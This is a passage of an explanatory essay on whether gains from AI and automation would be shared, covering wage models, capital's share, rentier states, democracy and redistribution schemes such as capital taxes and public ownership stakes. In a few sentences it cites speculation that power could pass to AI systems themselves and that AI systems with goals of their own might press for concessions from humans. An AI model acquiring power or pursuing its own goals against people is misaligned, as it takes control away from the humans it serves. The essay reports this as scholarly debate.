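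Even if 2% is right, it is weaker evidence about inequality than it seems. It covers only the extra profit from innovation, not the ordinary returns that owners earn on buildings, machines and land. Two per cent of $10 trillion is also $200 billion, enough to make a few people extremely powerful. And the estimate adds everyone's benefits together, so we can't tell from it whether workers who lost their jobs got any of them, or what happened to people who couldn't afford the product.

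### HIV drugs

In 1996, doctors found that a combination of three drugs could keep people with HIV alive. American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the next year. But the treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where few could pay even a small fraction of that.

India then granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so Indian companies could legally produce copies. In February 2001, the manufacturer Cipla offered the combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year, which suggests that production had accounted for less than half of the original price. Drug companies say that high prices fund research, which is partly true, but Africa accounted for only about 1% of their worldwide sales. Selling drugs cheaply there would have cost them little, unless customers in rich countries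 began to demand the same price.

It took a political fight, as well as a low price, to get the drugs to patients. In 1998, 39 drug companies sued to block a South African law that would have made cheaper medicines easier to obtain. They dropped the case in April 2001 after protests in several countries, led in South Africa by the Treatment Action Campaign. That November, the members of the World Trade Organization agreed that governments could override patents to protect public health. The Global Fund, founded in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR, announced in 2003, then paid for treatment on a large scale.

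Government policy was an obstacle too. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed treatment even when drugs were cheap or free. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

The price of HIV drugs fell after about five years, but treatment took 20 years to reach half of all people with HIV. Around two million people died of AIDS in 2004, the worst year, most of them in Africa. According to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were receiving treatment by the end of 2024. By then, a better combination of drugs cost less than $45 a year.

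The delay before new medicines reach poorer countries may be getting shorter. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, went on sale in the United States in 2025 at about $28,000 a year. Within months, two generic manufacturers agreed to sell it in 120 poorer countries from 2027 for $40 a year.

### Slow sharing, no sharing and harm

With average British wages and HIV treatment, the gains reached most people, but slowly. Growth helped in both cases, but political choices partly determined how long people waited. Africans got HIV drugs sooner because campaigners and governments fought for them, and this required no new discovery.

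The handloom weavers did not share in the gains. Their pay never recovered, though their grandchildren may have had good jobs on the railways. Neither patience nor faster growth elsewhere would have helped a weaver who was already 50. Weavers needed compensation while they were alive. They asked for a minimum wage, but Parliament rejected it in 1808. People with HIV who died before cheap drugs arrived also got no share of the gains, though the invention of the drugs had not made them worse off.

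The cotton gin harmed slaves on cotton plantations by making their work more valuable to the people who owned them. Higher demand for their labour meant harder work and a greater risk of being sold away from their families, whereas economists usually expect such demand to benefit workers. Without freedom, slaves could not claim any of the value they produced. Factory-farmed chickens are in a similar position, since they can neither bargain nor leave.

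## How automation could enrich owners and leave most people poorer

British wages eventually caught up with output because the new factories, railways and offices still needed people to run them. A machine that can do a person's whole job would not need anyone to run it. Economists broadly agree that such machines could make some workers poorer while the economy grows. They disagree about whether workers as a group could become poorer, and much of the disagreement is about what would still be scarce once machines were plentiful.

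### Substitutes and complements

A machine substitutes for workers if it does their work, and complements them if it makes their work more valuable. The same software can do both. An AI system that writes invoices replaces a bookkeeper, but it gives a plumber time to visit another customer.

If a machine can do everything an employer wants from a worker, the worker's pay can't stay above the machine's cost for long. Suppose AI checks insurance claims as well as a person, for 50 cents each. A clerk who checks 20 claims an hour can't keep earning more than $10 an hour, because the insurer would switch to the AI. If the AI's price falls to 5 cents a claim, the limit falls to $1 an hour. Contracts, laws and customers who prefer a person can delay the switch, but the insurer still has a reason to make it.

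Few clerks would work for $1 an hour, so most would look for other jobs. If machines can't do those jobs, the clerks may lose little, though the influx of clerks could lower pay in those jobs. Under transformative AI, machines could do every job, and the cost of running them would limit everyone's pay. That limit could still be high. If the AI and robots that replace a surgeon cost $1,000 an hour to run, an equally good surgeon could charge up to that much.

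### When a smaller share means a smaller income

Labour income is the labour share times output, so if the share falls from s₀ to s₁ while output grows from Y₀ to Y₁, labour income rises only if

Y₁ / Y₀ > s₀ / s₁.

Suppose labour's share of output falls from 60% to 20%. Output must more than triple for labour income to rise. If it only doubles, from 100 to 200, labour income falls from 60 to 40.

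The speed of the change matters a great deal. An economy growing by 3% a year takes 37 years to triple. If the labour share dropped to 20% within a decade at that growth rate, output would rise from 100 to about 134, but labour income would fall from 60 to 27. At 10% growth, output would triple in under 12 years.

Economists usually measure output after adjusting for prices, so the rule already counts cheaper goods, provided that workers buy the same things as everyone else, which they often don't. Suppose a worker earns $3,000 a month and spends half on rent and half on things that machines can make. If the worker's pay falls to $2,000, those things become two-thirds cheaper and the rent stays the same, the old purchases cost $1,500 + $500 = $2,000, exactly the new pay. A steeper fall in prices would leave the worker better off than before. But if the rent rises to $2,000, the worker breaks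 even only if everything else is free.

### The case that workers as a group must gain

When machines earn a high return, people build more of them until competition pushes the return down to what savers require. The remaining gains go to whoever supplies what people can't build more of, which so far has mainly meant workers.

In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) turn this into a proof. They assume that markets are competitive, the interest rate is constant, and doubling every input doubles output. Average real wages must then rise as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that these goods have been getting relatively cheaper. Even if they become relatively more expensive, at least one type of worker must gain, and all workers gain if they can move freely between occupations.

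In the working-paper version, Caselli and Manning (2017) prove the simplest case from an accounting identity:

total wages = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital.

For example, suppose a country produces 100 a year after paying for materials. Its capital is worth 500, and interest and depreciation together come to 10% of that, so owners receive 50 and workers receive 50. An invention then raises output to 110 with the same capital. Owners still receive 10% of 500, so wages rise to 60. If the invention makes it worthwhile to build more machines, the output they add covers their cost.

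Workers could lose if these assumptions don't hold. If the invention also raised the interest rate by three percentage points, owners would receive 65 and workers only 45. Firms with more market power could raise their prices and keep the gain. The owners of some other scarce input, such as a rare metal that every robot needs, could do the same. Average wages can also rise while most workers lose, if a minority gains enough.

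The proof also doesn't cover robots that are identical to people or better. Caselli and Manning note that labour would then no longer be scarce. Wages would eventually fall to zero, but under perfect competition so would all prices. Their method compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it can't describe how people would live during the adjustment.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines AI that could do any valuable work, given enough computing power. Computing power would be limited at any moment, so using it to replace a worker would take it away from another task. A worker whose job AI can also do would therefore earn whatever the computing power needed to replace them could have produced elsewhere.

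Suppose 100 units of compute could replace all workers, and each unit produces one unit of output. An economy with 100 units of compute has an output of 200, and workers receive half, or 100. If compute grows to 9,900 units, output rises to 10,000 and workers still receive 100, which is 1%. As compute grows, the labour share falls towards zero without anyone's pay falling.

Restrepo also argues that workers' combined pay can't drop below its level before AI. A cross-section of the workforce could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as before. If such a group earned less than that in total outside the zone, moving them into it would raise the economy's output. But a competitive economy already uses workers where they produce most, so their combined pay must be at least as high.

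Some people could still end up worse off, especially if AI improves in jumps. A breakthrough can cut the pay of everyone with a particular skill at once if firms already have plenty of compute and lack only a method for automating the work. If compute is the main limit, firms automate gradually and workers have time to find other work.

### When land is scarce

People in the zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails in that case. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe how machines that fully replace workers can leave those workers worse off in this way.

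A simplified farm with 100 hectares and 100 workers illustrates the problem. Its harvest in tonnes is the square root of hectares × hands, where a hand can be a person or a robot. Competition sets each hand's pay at the amount one more hand would add to the harvest. Then 300 robots join the workers, each as productive as a worker.

| Tonnes received by | Before the robots | After the robots |
|---|---|---|
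| Workers | 50 | 25 |
| Robot owners | 0 | 75 |
| Landowners | 50 | 100 |
| Total harvest | 100 | 200 |

The harvest doubles, but the workers' pay halves. The workers could leave and farm without robots, but rent has risen from half a tonne to 1 tonne a hectare. At best they could rent 25 hectares, grow 50 tonnes and keep 25, the same as they earn working alongside the robots. The landowners' extra 50 tonnes are economic rent, because the land would be there without that payment.

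If the workers had owned the land, their income would have risen from 100 tonnes to 125. Restrepo argues that the same is true of the whole economy, where wages and the returns to land must rise combined, even if wages alone fall. He also thinks AI would limit the problem by helping to expand the supply of energy and usable land.

So far, scarce resources don't seem to be absorbing most of the gains from technology. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and show few signs of recovering their old importance. But local shortages have already appeared. Marciniak (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that, from 2022, builders of some West London housing developments learned they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity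 connection, partly because data centres had used up grid capacity. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. These places lack power lines and substations, which people can build, so the shortages are more like delays than like the farm's fixed limit of 100 hectares.

### How some workers can lose while everyone else gains

Work that AI can't do can limit what machines produce, as land can. If AI can do one kind of work but not the work that goes with it, the workers it replaces can lose a great deal even when no landlord or monopolist takes a share.

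In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026), Jackson and Kanik divide workers into three groups. Replaceable workers, such as customer-service staff and routine coders, compete directly with AI. AI builders, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to make AI but could also work elsewhere. The rest, such as nurses and managers, use AI without building it or competing with it.

Replaceable workers and AI do the same tasks, so a replaceable worker's wage equals the price of the AI that could do the job. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and so does the wage. The table gives rounded figures calculated with Jackson and Kanik's formulas for one of their illustrative cases, in which the groups are equally large and only AI builders make AI. It starts at the point where AI becomes worth using, with output there set at 100.

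| Productivity of AI | Total output | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Pay of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 110 | 18 | 55 | 37 |
| 6 | 127 | 12 | 72 | 42 |

By the last row, output has grown by 27%, while replaceable workers still have jobs but have lost almost two-thirds of their pay. The labour share of income is 100% in every row, because people build the AI and competition leaves no profit. A steady labour share in real statistics therefore wouldn't prove that most workers were safe from pay cuts.

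Workers' combined pay rises in this example, as Restrepo says it should, but the increase doesn't go to the people who compete with AI. Whether most people get poorer depends on how many are replaceable, and the equal groups used here are only an illustration.

Retraining would help the people who become AI builders, but it wouldn't narrow the pay gap. More builders would make AI cheaper, which would lower the pay of workers still competing with it. In a version of the model where replaceable workers can do part of the work of building AI, such as training and checking it, their pay falls while firms are adopting AI and then begins to rise with output again.

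In this model, a single seller of AI would charge more for it than competing sellers would, so firms would replace fewer workers and replaceable workers' wages would fall less. Total output would also be lower. Competition among AI sellers would therefore benefit the economy as a whole but leave the workers AI replaces worse off, unless someone compensates them.

### Would owners receive almost everything?

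The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right about the future. In the past, extra capital was of little use without extra workers, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages. Once robots can hold the hammers, they argue, more capital will no longer need more people. They expect capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, to approach 100%.

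People's incomes would then depend on what they own. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for income in the United States, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth after subtracting their debts. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly ordinary homes that would gain little from automation. The highest Gini coefficient for income recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that with full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at something like 0.95, or keep rising if the richest people save more and find better investments than everyone else.

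They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Since about 1950, poor countries have grown faster on average by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. Companies have no reason to build a factory where labour is cheap if it doesn't need workers.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts it will approach 100%. That would require either human work to become worthless in every task or capital to keep growing faster than labour income forever. Investors will keep adding capital only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder. A $1,000 chip that loses a tenth of its value each year has to earn about $150 a year for an investor who wants a 5% return. If better chips come out so quickly that the chip loses half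 its value each year, it has to earn $550. Capital's share might therefore level off at 60% or 70%.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine that AI replaces all human labour while property laws stay the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also notes that people found new work when farming stopped needing most of them. The farming example is a good reason to doubt that full automation is near, but it is a weak reply to the forecast itself, because displaced farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated, and this forecast depends most on the assumption of full automation.

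Albrecht's objection is convincing, but the difference between 70% and 100% matters more for inequality than for poverty. If the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, labour income would fall unless output more than doubled. If it fell to 1%, workers could still be richer than today if output grew more than sixtyfold. People with no wealth, such as the quarter of Americans mentioned above, are most at risk. They would be poor compared with owners in either case, but would have no income only if their work became worthless and nobody gave them anything.

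### Jobs and pay up to late 2026

Researchers have clear evidence that AI makes many workers more productive. Marciniak describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents. AI assistance raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, and the least experienced agents improved most. At that rate, a company would need about 13% fewer hours of work if customers brought the same number of problems, and the same hours as before if they brought 15% more.

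Some people have already lost income to AI. Marciniak also cites Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), who found that freelancers' employment and earnings fell in occupations highly exposed to AI that generates text and images, even for those with a good track record.

Evidence from regular employees is more mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on their average earnings or hours by 2024. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used American payroll records up to mid-2025, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.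 Employers may be cutting back on hiring before they cut pay or dismiss anyone, in which case average wages would show the effect late. AI has also improved a great deal since both datasets ended.

Call centres are a useful test because AI can already handle many routine calls. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that large American companies have cut thousands of customer-support jobs at home. Those cuts fit Jackson and Kanik's model, in which AI pushes replaceable workers out of the tasks it can do.

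The Philippines is an important exception. Outsource Accelerator also reports that employment in the country's call centres nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Much of that growth came before AI could hold a useful conversation, but *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) finds that employment in overseas call centres was still rising fast in August 2026.

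One explanation is that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies offer more customer service and need more people overall. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Another is that companies are moving jobs from expensive countries to cheaper ones, as they did before AI. If so, customer service employment can keep growing in the Philippines while it shrinks in the United States, until AI costs less than Filipino agents too.

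More cuts may be coming. Gartner (2026), a business research company, surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in late 2025 and found that 31% had laid off front-line staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. Not all of those plans will necessarily lead to layoffs, and 85% of the leaders were giving their human agents wider responsibilities.

The labour share has fallen, but most of the decline came before generative AI. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) note that over the previous forty years, labour's share of American income fell while incomes in the lower half of the distribution stagnated. They examine automation as a possible cause and argue that it can increase inequality by raising the return on wealth as well as by lowering some wages. The worldwide decline has been small. In 2024 the International Labour Organization estimated that workers' share of income had fallen by 1.6 percentage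 points in twenty years, to 52.4%. By the rule above, output had to grow by only about 3% to offset this, and it grew far more.

These figures can show that some people have lost work or pay because of AI, and that it hasn't yet made workers as a group poorer. They can't show what would happen if AI could replace most workers, because that hasn't happened. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio. Altman and Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree on whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. They also disagree on how to weigh the benefits of a transition against the harms of instability, and employment statistics couldn't settle that.

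### Who owns AI and who can use it

Ownership of AI companies is concentrated among founders, early employees and large investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, whose shares most people can't buy, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Small investors can own a little of some private AI companies indirectly, for example by buying shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, but 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

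Far more people use AI than own it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT alone in 2023. AI models have also become cheaper to run. Marciniak notes that lower costs, smaller models and models that anyone can download make it easier for new companies to compete, though they still depend on advanced chips and large data centres that few firms control.

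This is good evidence against the fear that only the rich will be able to use AI. A farmer with a phone can get advice that once required an expert, and much of the benefit may never appear in anyone's income. But people still need an income to pay rent, and cheaper AI threatens the workers it can replace by lowering the most they can charge. A translator who gets free medical advice from a chatbot may have lost customers to the same chatbot. Whether they are better off overall depends on how often they are ill and how much work they lost.

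## Would those who own the technology share the gains?

If machines take over nearly all paid work, people who own little will live on whatever reaches them from the owners, directly or through a government. Elon Musk forecasts that money will stop mattering by 2036, but he doesn't address this transfer. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying, "What do you want money for? You want money for goods and services." Musk argues that once robots and AI make more of both than anyone could consume, money will have no purpose and falling prices will become the main economic problem.

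But falling prices help only people who have something to spend. If prices drop by 99%, someone with $10 a week can buy a hundred times as much, while someone with no income still can't buy anything. That person needs a legal right to support, a gift or a share in the machines. This is why Vinod Khosla answered that the forecast holds only if politics permits it. Musk's "universal high income" depends on the same condition, because somebody has to pay for it.

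### The loss of leverage

Pessimists doubt that politics will permit it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary people won rights and income partly because elites needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI and robots will remove that need.
3. People whom elites don't need will lose their power to bargain.
4. They will then have only the goodwill of elites to protect them, and goodwill will not be enough.

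*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a book-length essay, argues that governments and companies invest in people because they get a return. A government that lives on income tax gains from building schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A software company gives its engineers free meals because they could leave for a competitor. If AI does the work, neither gets a return on this spending. The essay adds that parents' demand for human teachers, which some people say will always exist, won't matter if nobody has a reason to fund the schools.

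In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) emphasize that AI could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but robots might do neither. People could lose this influence without anyone planning it, as each company and army replaces them to keep up with its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also think power could pass to the AI systems themselves, in which case today's elites would lose it too. A booming economy could hide the change, because people might stay comfortable for a long time while they lost influence.

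Changes in military technology have shifted power before. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and according to *The Intelligence Curse*, power and wealth then became more evenly spread. An army of robots could concentrate power again.

According to Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an earlier version of one of the essay's chapters added that people's wealth rankings could become fixed. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return on savings. If all wealth grew a thousandfold, someone with $1,000 would end up with $1 million, and someone with $1 billion would end up with $1 trillion. Both would be much richer, but the second would still have a million times as much as the first,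 and a person who started with nothing would still have nothing. Nobody could catch up by working hard or founding a company, because AI would do both better.

*The benevolence of the butcher* describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the robots and could trade with one another and ignore everyone else. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not from his benevolence. Sam Altman has proposed taxing capital to pay everyone an income. The post objects that this relies on benevolence, which isn't quite right, because taxes are compulsory. The owners don't have to be kind if the government is able and willing to make them pay.

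### How far self-interest explains reform

History partly supports the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments needed educated workers and motivated armies, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, educated their people under dictatorships and became democracies about two generations later.

Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its colonies in 1833 fits the premise less well. Parliament freed hundreds of thousands of people who had no votes, at a cost of £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending. Campaigners had spent decades persuading the public that slavery was wrong. But a large revolt in Jamaica had also frightened Parliament, and all the money went to the slave owners. Moral persuasion can evidently achieve a great deal, though people with power may make sure they are compensated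 first.

The second premise holds only if machines can do nearly everything, including the work of soldiers. As long as some essential work needs people, the people who do it can strike. The argument is therefore about a possible future, not about any technology in use now.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money from oil or mineral rents rather than from their people's work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn that AI could make every country like this. They say that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

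Some autocrats share resource wealth more widely than others. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. One autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle took the money.

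Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money spend it on the public when they fear being overthrown by it. One example is Oman, whose sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. This is evidence against the third premise as stated, because Omanis had bargaining power even though the state hardly needed their work. But it also supports the broader argument by suggesting that rulers share because they feel threatened. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will remove that threat too, since a government with constant surveillance and cheap armed drones could stop a revolt before it began.

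Norway shares its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and the national oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But when Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which *The Intelligence Curse* cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

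The essay's best case for AI is a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", which would be very good for most people alive today. We can't judge from Norway how likely this is, though, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government still needs them.

*The Intelligence Curse* also proposes watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies, which was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. If that share rises towards the levels that oil and mining provide in rentier states, it would be a warning that governments are coming to depend on AI companies instead of people. But the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining and Norway gets 30% from oil, and the two countries treat their citizens very differently. A rising share would therefore show that a government needs its people less, but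 not how it will treat them.

### Votes without work

Pensioners show that people can keep a large income without working. Social Security, the American public pension scheme, pays about 70 million people and costs roughly $1.6 trillion a year. Politicians are afraid to cut it, partly because older people are more likely to vote. In the 2024 election, about 75% of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24.

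Pensioners have advantages that unemployed people might lack. They paid into the scheme while they worked, their children would have to support them without it, and most younger voters expect to be old one day. But if AI replaced most workers, the people who needed support would be a majority. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this central to their reply to the pessimists in *Liberalism Forever*. They argue that voters don't want to starve and that democracies respond to that kind of pressure with taxes and transfers.

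They also explain why elected leaders spend on the public even if they care only about power. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on winning support. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers can give each of them $1 million. A president who needs 25 million voters could give each only $40, and would do better to build hospitals that all of them can use. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the voters have jobs.

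A harder question is why elites would keep such a system. Goldstein and Salib describe a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When revolution threatens, the rich would rather pay the poor than fight them. But the poor expect the payments to stop once the danger has passed, so they may revolt anyway. Giving them the vote solves this, because the vote is much harder to take away than payments are to stop.

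Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would lose this incentive to share if revolution became impossible, but they think it may remain possible. New technology could put dangerous weapons within ordinary people's reach, and AI systems with goals of their own might be poor and want redistribution too. Neither possibility is very reassuring. A weapon that lets a few people kill millions gives power to those few people, and AI systems that won concessions would have no obvious reason to share them with humans.

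However, the theory explains why elites grant the vote, and people in democracies already have it. Taking it away would require a coup, or at least the cooperation of courts, police and soldiers. Owners also depend on the law, because courts and police remove anyone else who tries to run their data centres. Zvi notes that forecasts of extreme inequality assume that private property stays secure indefinitely, and that their proposed remedies assume a government can tax it. A state strong enough to protect a trillion-dollar fortune is probably strong enough to tax it, unless the owners control the state.

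Much therefore depends on whom the machines obey. A coup would be harder than it is now if robot soldiers followed only lawful orders, but easier if they were loyal to one president, who would have no officers to persuade. Alexander suggests that governments check whether the written rules AI companies give their models tell them to side with the company or the government if the two conflict. Alexander also thinks it fairly likely that governments will step in, and that voters who oppose wealth taxes today will change their minds when they face "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

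People may also act before they lose their leverage. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen expects much more opposition to AI once it starts to change daily life. Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to pass taxes on AI early, while they still have an incentive to.

Early laws could still fail later. *Is Democracy a Fad* argues that a two-century trend is weak evidence that democracy will last. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years and then stopped. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution itself could weaken voters. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens' cooperation, but it can threaten to cut off people who depend on its payments, as an official could with someone on Basic Assistance in *The Expanse*. Payments that go to everyone by right would reduce this danger, as long as courts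 enforce the right.

The third premise is too strong, because votes and laws can protect people who do no work. A weaker, more plausible version is that voters could stay in control for a long time after full automation, but would have fewer ways to regain control if they ever lost it. Today, a government that ignored an election would face strikes, unpaid taxes and perhaps mutiny. With full automation, it would have much less to fear from any of these.

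### How cheap sharing could become

The fourth premise, that goodwill is not enough, depends partly on how much the owners would have to give up. If world output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. Shared equally among today's population, that 1% would give everyone today's average income, a little over $14,000 a year. Most people now live on less than this, because high incomes pull the average up. In general,

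payment per person = share given away × growth in output ÷ growth in population × today's average income.

The owners would have to give 2% if the population doubled, or 10% if output grew only tenfold. The payment would also buy less if land or housing became more expensive.

Hundredfold growth takes 156 years at 3% a year, 48 years at 10%, and 18 years at 30%. People who lost their jobs early on would need help long before that help became cheap. Jackson and Kanik show that sharing can become more expensive before it becomes cheaper. The table again uses their illustrative economy, where AI lowers the pay of replaceable workers and raises the pay of AI builders. It shows the tax on AI builders' pay needed to fund each of two goals.

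| Productivity of AI | Tax that restores replaceable workers' old pay | Tax that gives all groups an equal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 33% |
| 6 | 29% | 42% |
| 10 | 28% | 45% |
| 100 | 16% | 50% |

As AI improves, the tax needed to keep replaceable workers from losing anything peaks at around 29% and then falls, because the builders become so rich that a small part of their pay covers the workers' losses. The tax needed for equal sharing keeps rising, because the gap between the two groups keeps widening.

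### Ability and willingness

Rich countries can already afford to share far more than they do, though, so the gains from technology may not be shared even if sharing them is affordable. The 811 million people in extreme poverty live on an average of about $1.95 a day. Raising each of them to the World Bank's line of $3 would take about $310 billion a year, less than 0.2% of world output on the same measure. Wars and corrupt governments would stop some of the money from arriving, but they don't explain the whole shortfall. Rich countries gave 0.33% of their national income in aid of all kinds in 2024, less than half the target that the United Nations set in 1970.

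Goodwill has still done a lot. American taxpayers paid for HIV treatment for millions of Africans whose labour they didn't need and who could not vote the American government out. Then, in January 2025, that government froze most foreign aid, and some clinics that relied on it closed.

Companies can also abandon commitments to share their gains. OpenAI once limited its investors to at most 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit was to go to a nonprofit that was supposed to benefit humanity. Alexander considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and worried when OpenAI announced plans to drop the cap. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and the company eventually paid out $10 trillion. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have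 received at least $9 trillion. With 26%, it would get $2.6 trillion. That is still an enormous gift, but the public had no say in the change, apart from the state officials who reviewed it.

### Ways of sharing

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares several ways governments and owners could share the gains at three stages of automation. In the first stage AI is only a tool, in the second it does some essential tasks alone, and in the third it does all of them. The paper uses a simple model to work out whether inequality would rise or fall, but doesn't forecast by how much or when.

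How far a universal basic income reduces inequality depends mainly on who pays for it. Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, and that source would dry up as wages became a smaller part of the economy. They could tax capital instead. If all income came from capital, and the government taxed it at a rate t and divided the money equally, each person would receive

(1 − t) × their own capital income + t × the average capital income.

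If capital income averaged $100,000 per person and a 20% tax on it were shared equally, someone who owned nothing would get $20,000 a year. Someone with $10 million a year in capital income would have $8.02 million after the tax and the payment. A payment fixed at $20,000 would fall further behind as the economy grew, so Growiec and colleagues recommend tying it to total capital income.

Universal basic capital gives people a share in the companies themselves, and it is the only policy in the comparison that changes who owns the machines. If a public fund owned 20% of all capital and paid out the earnings equally, everyone's income would be the same as under the 20% tax, but the payments would grow automatically with the economy. Owners who pay a tax also have a reason every year to hide their income, move it abroad or lobby for a lower rate.

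Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these shares. When Russia gave each citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992, many people sold theirs for very little, which helped a small group gain control of much of the country's industry.

Irwin, Wu and Barez favour a token tax, a charge on each small unit of text or data that an AI model processes. Growiec and colleagues find that this could reduce inequality early on but would stop working later. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, while the scarce chips and robots that run it earn almost everything. Taxes on consumption don't discourage investment during the transition, but they would leave most of the economy untaxed if AI systems eventually used most of its output for something other than human consumption.

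Some AI executives say they would accept higher taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei's prediction that the solution will "involve taxes on people like me", and OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. Such statements make reform easier, but a company that supports higher taxes in general can still oppose every bill that would impose them.

If each of Anthropic's seven founders were worth $1 trillion, their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth would come to $5.6 trillion, or a single payment of about $675 for every person alive. The same money could close the extreme poverty gap described above for about 18 years. A pledge can therefore do a great deal of good if the donors choose well, but they decide where the money goes. Founders can also keep control of a company after giving away most of their shares, if the shares they keep carry extra votes.

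| Means of sharing | Who has to agree | What people gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from ordinary taxes | A legislature, again at every budget | Income |
| Tax on capital, divided equally | A legislature, and other countries if capital can move | Income |
| Public ownership stake | A legislature, and usually courts if it takes shares from existing owners | Income, and power if citizens control the votes |
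| Voluntary pledge | The donor | Whatever the donor decides to fund |

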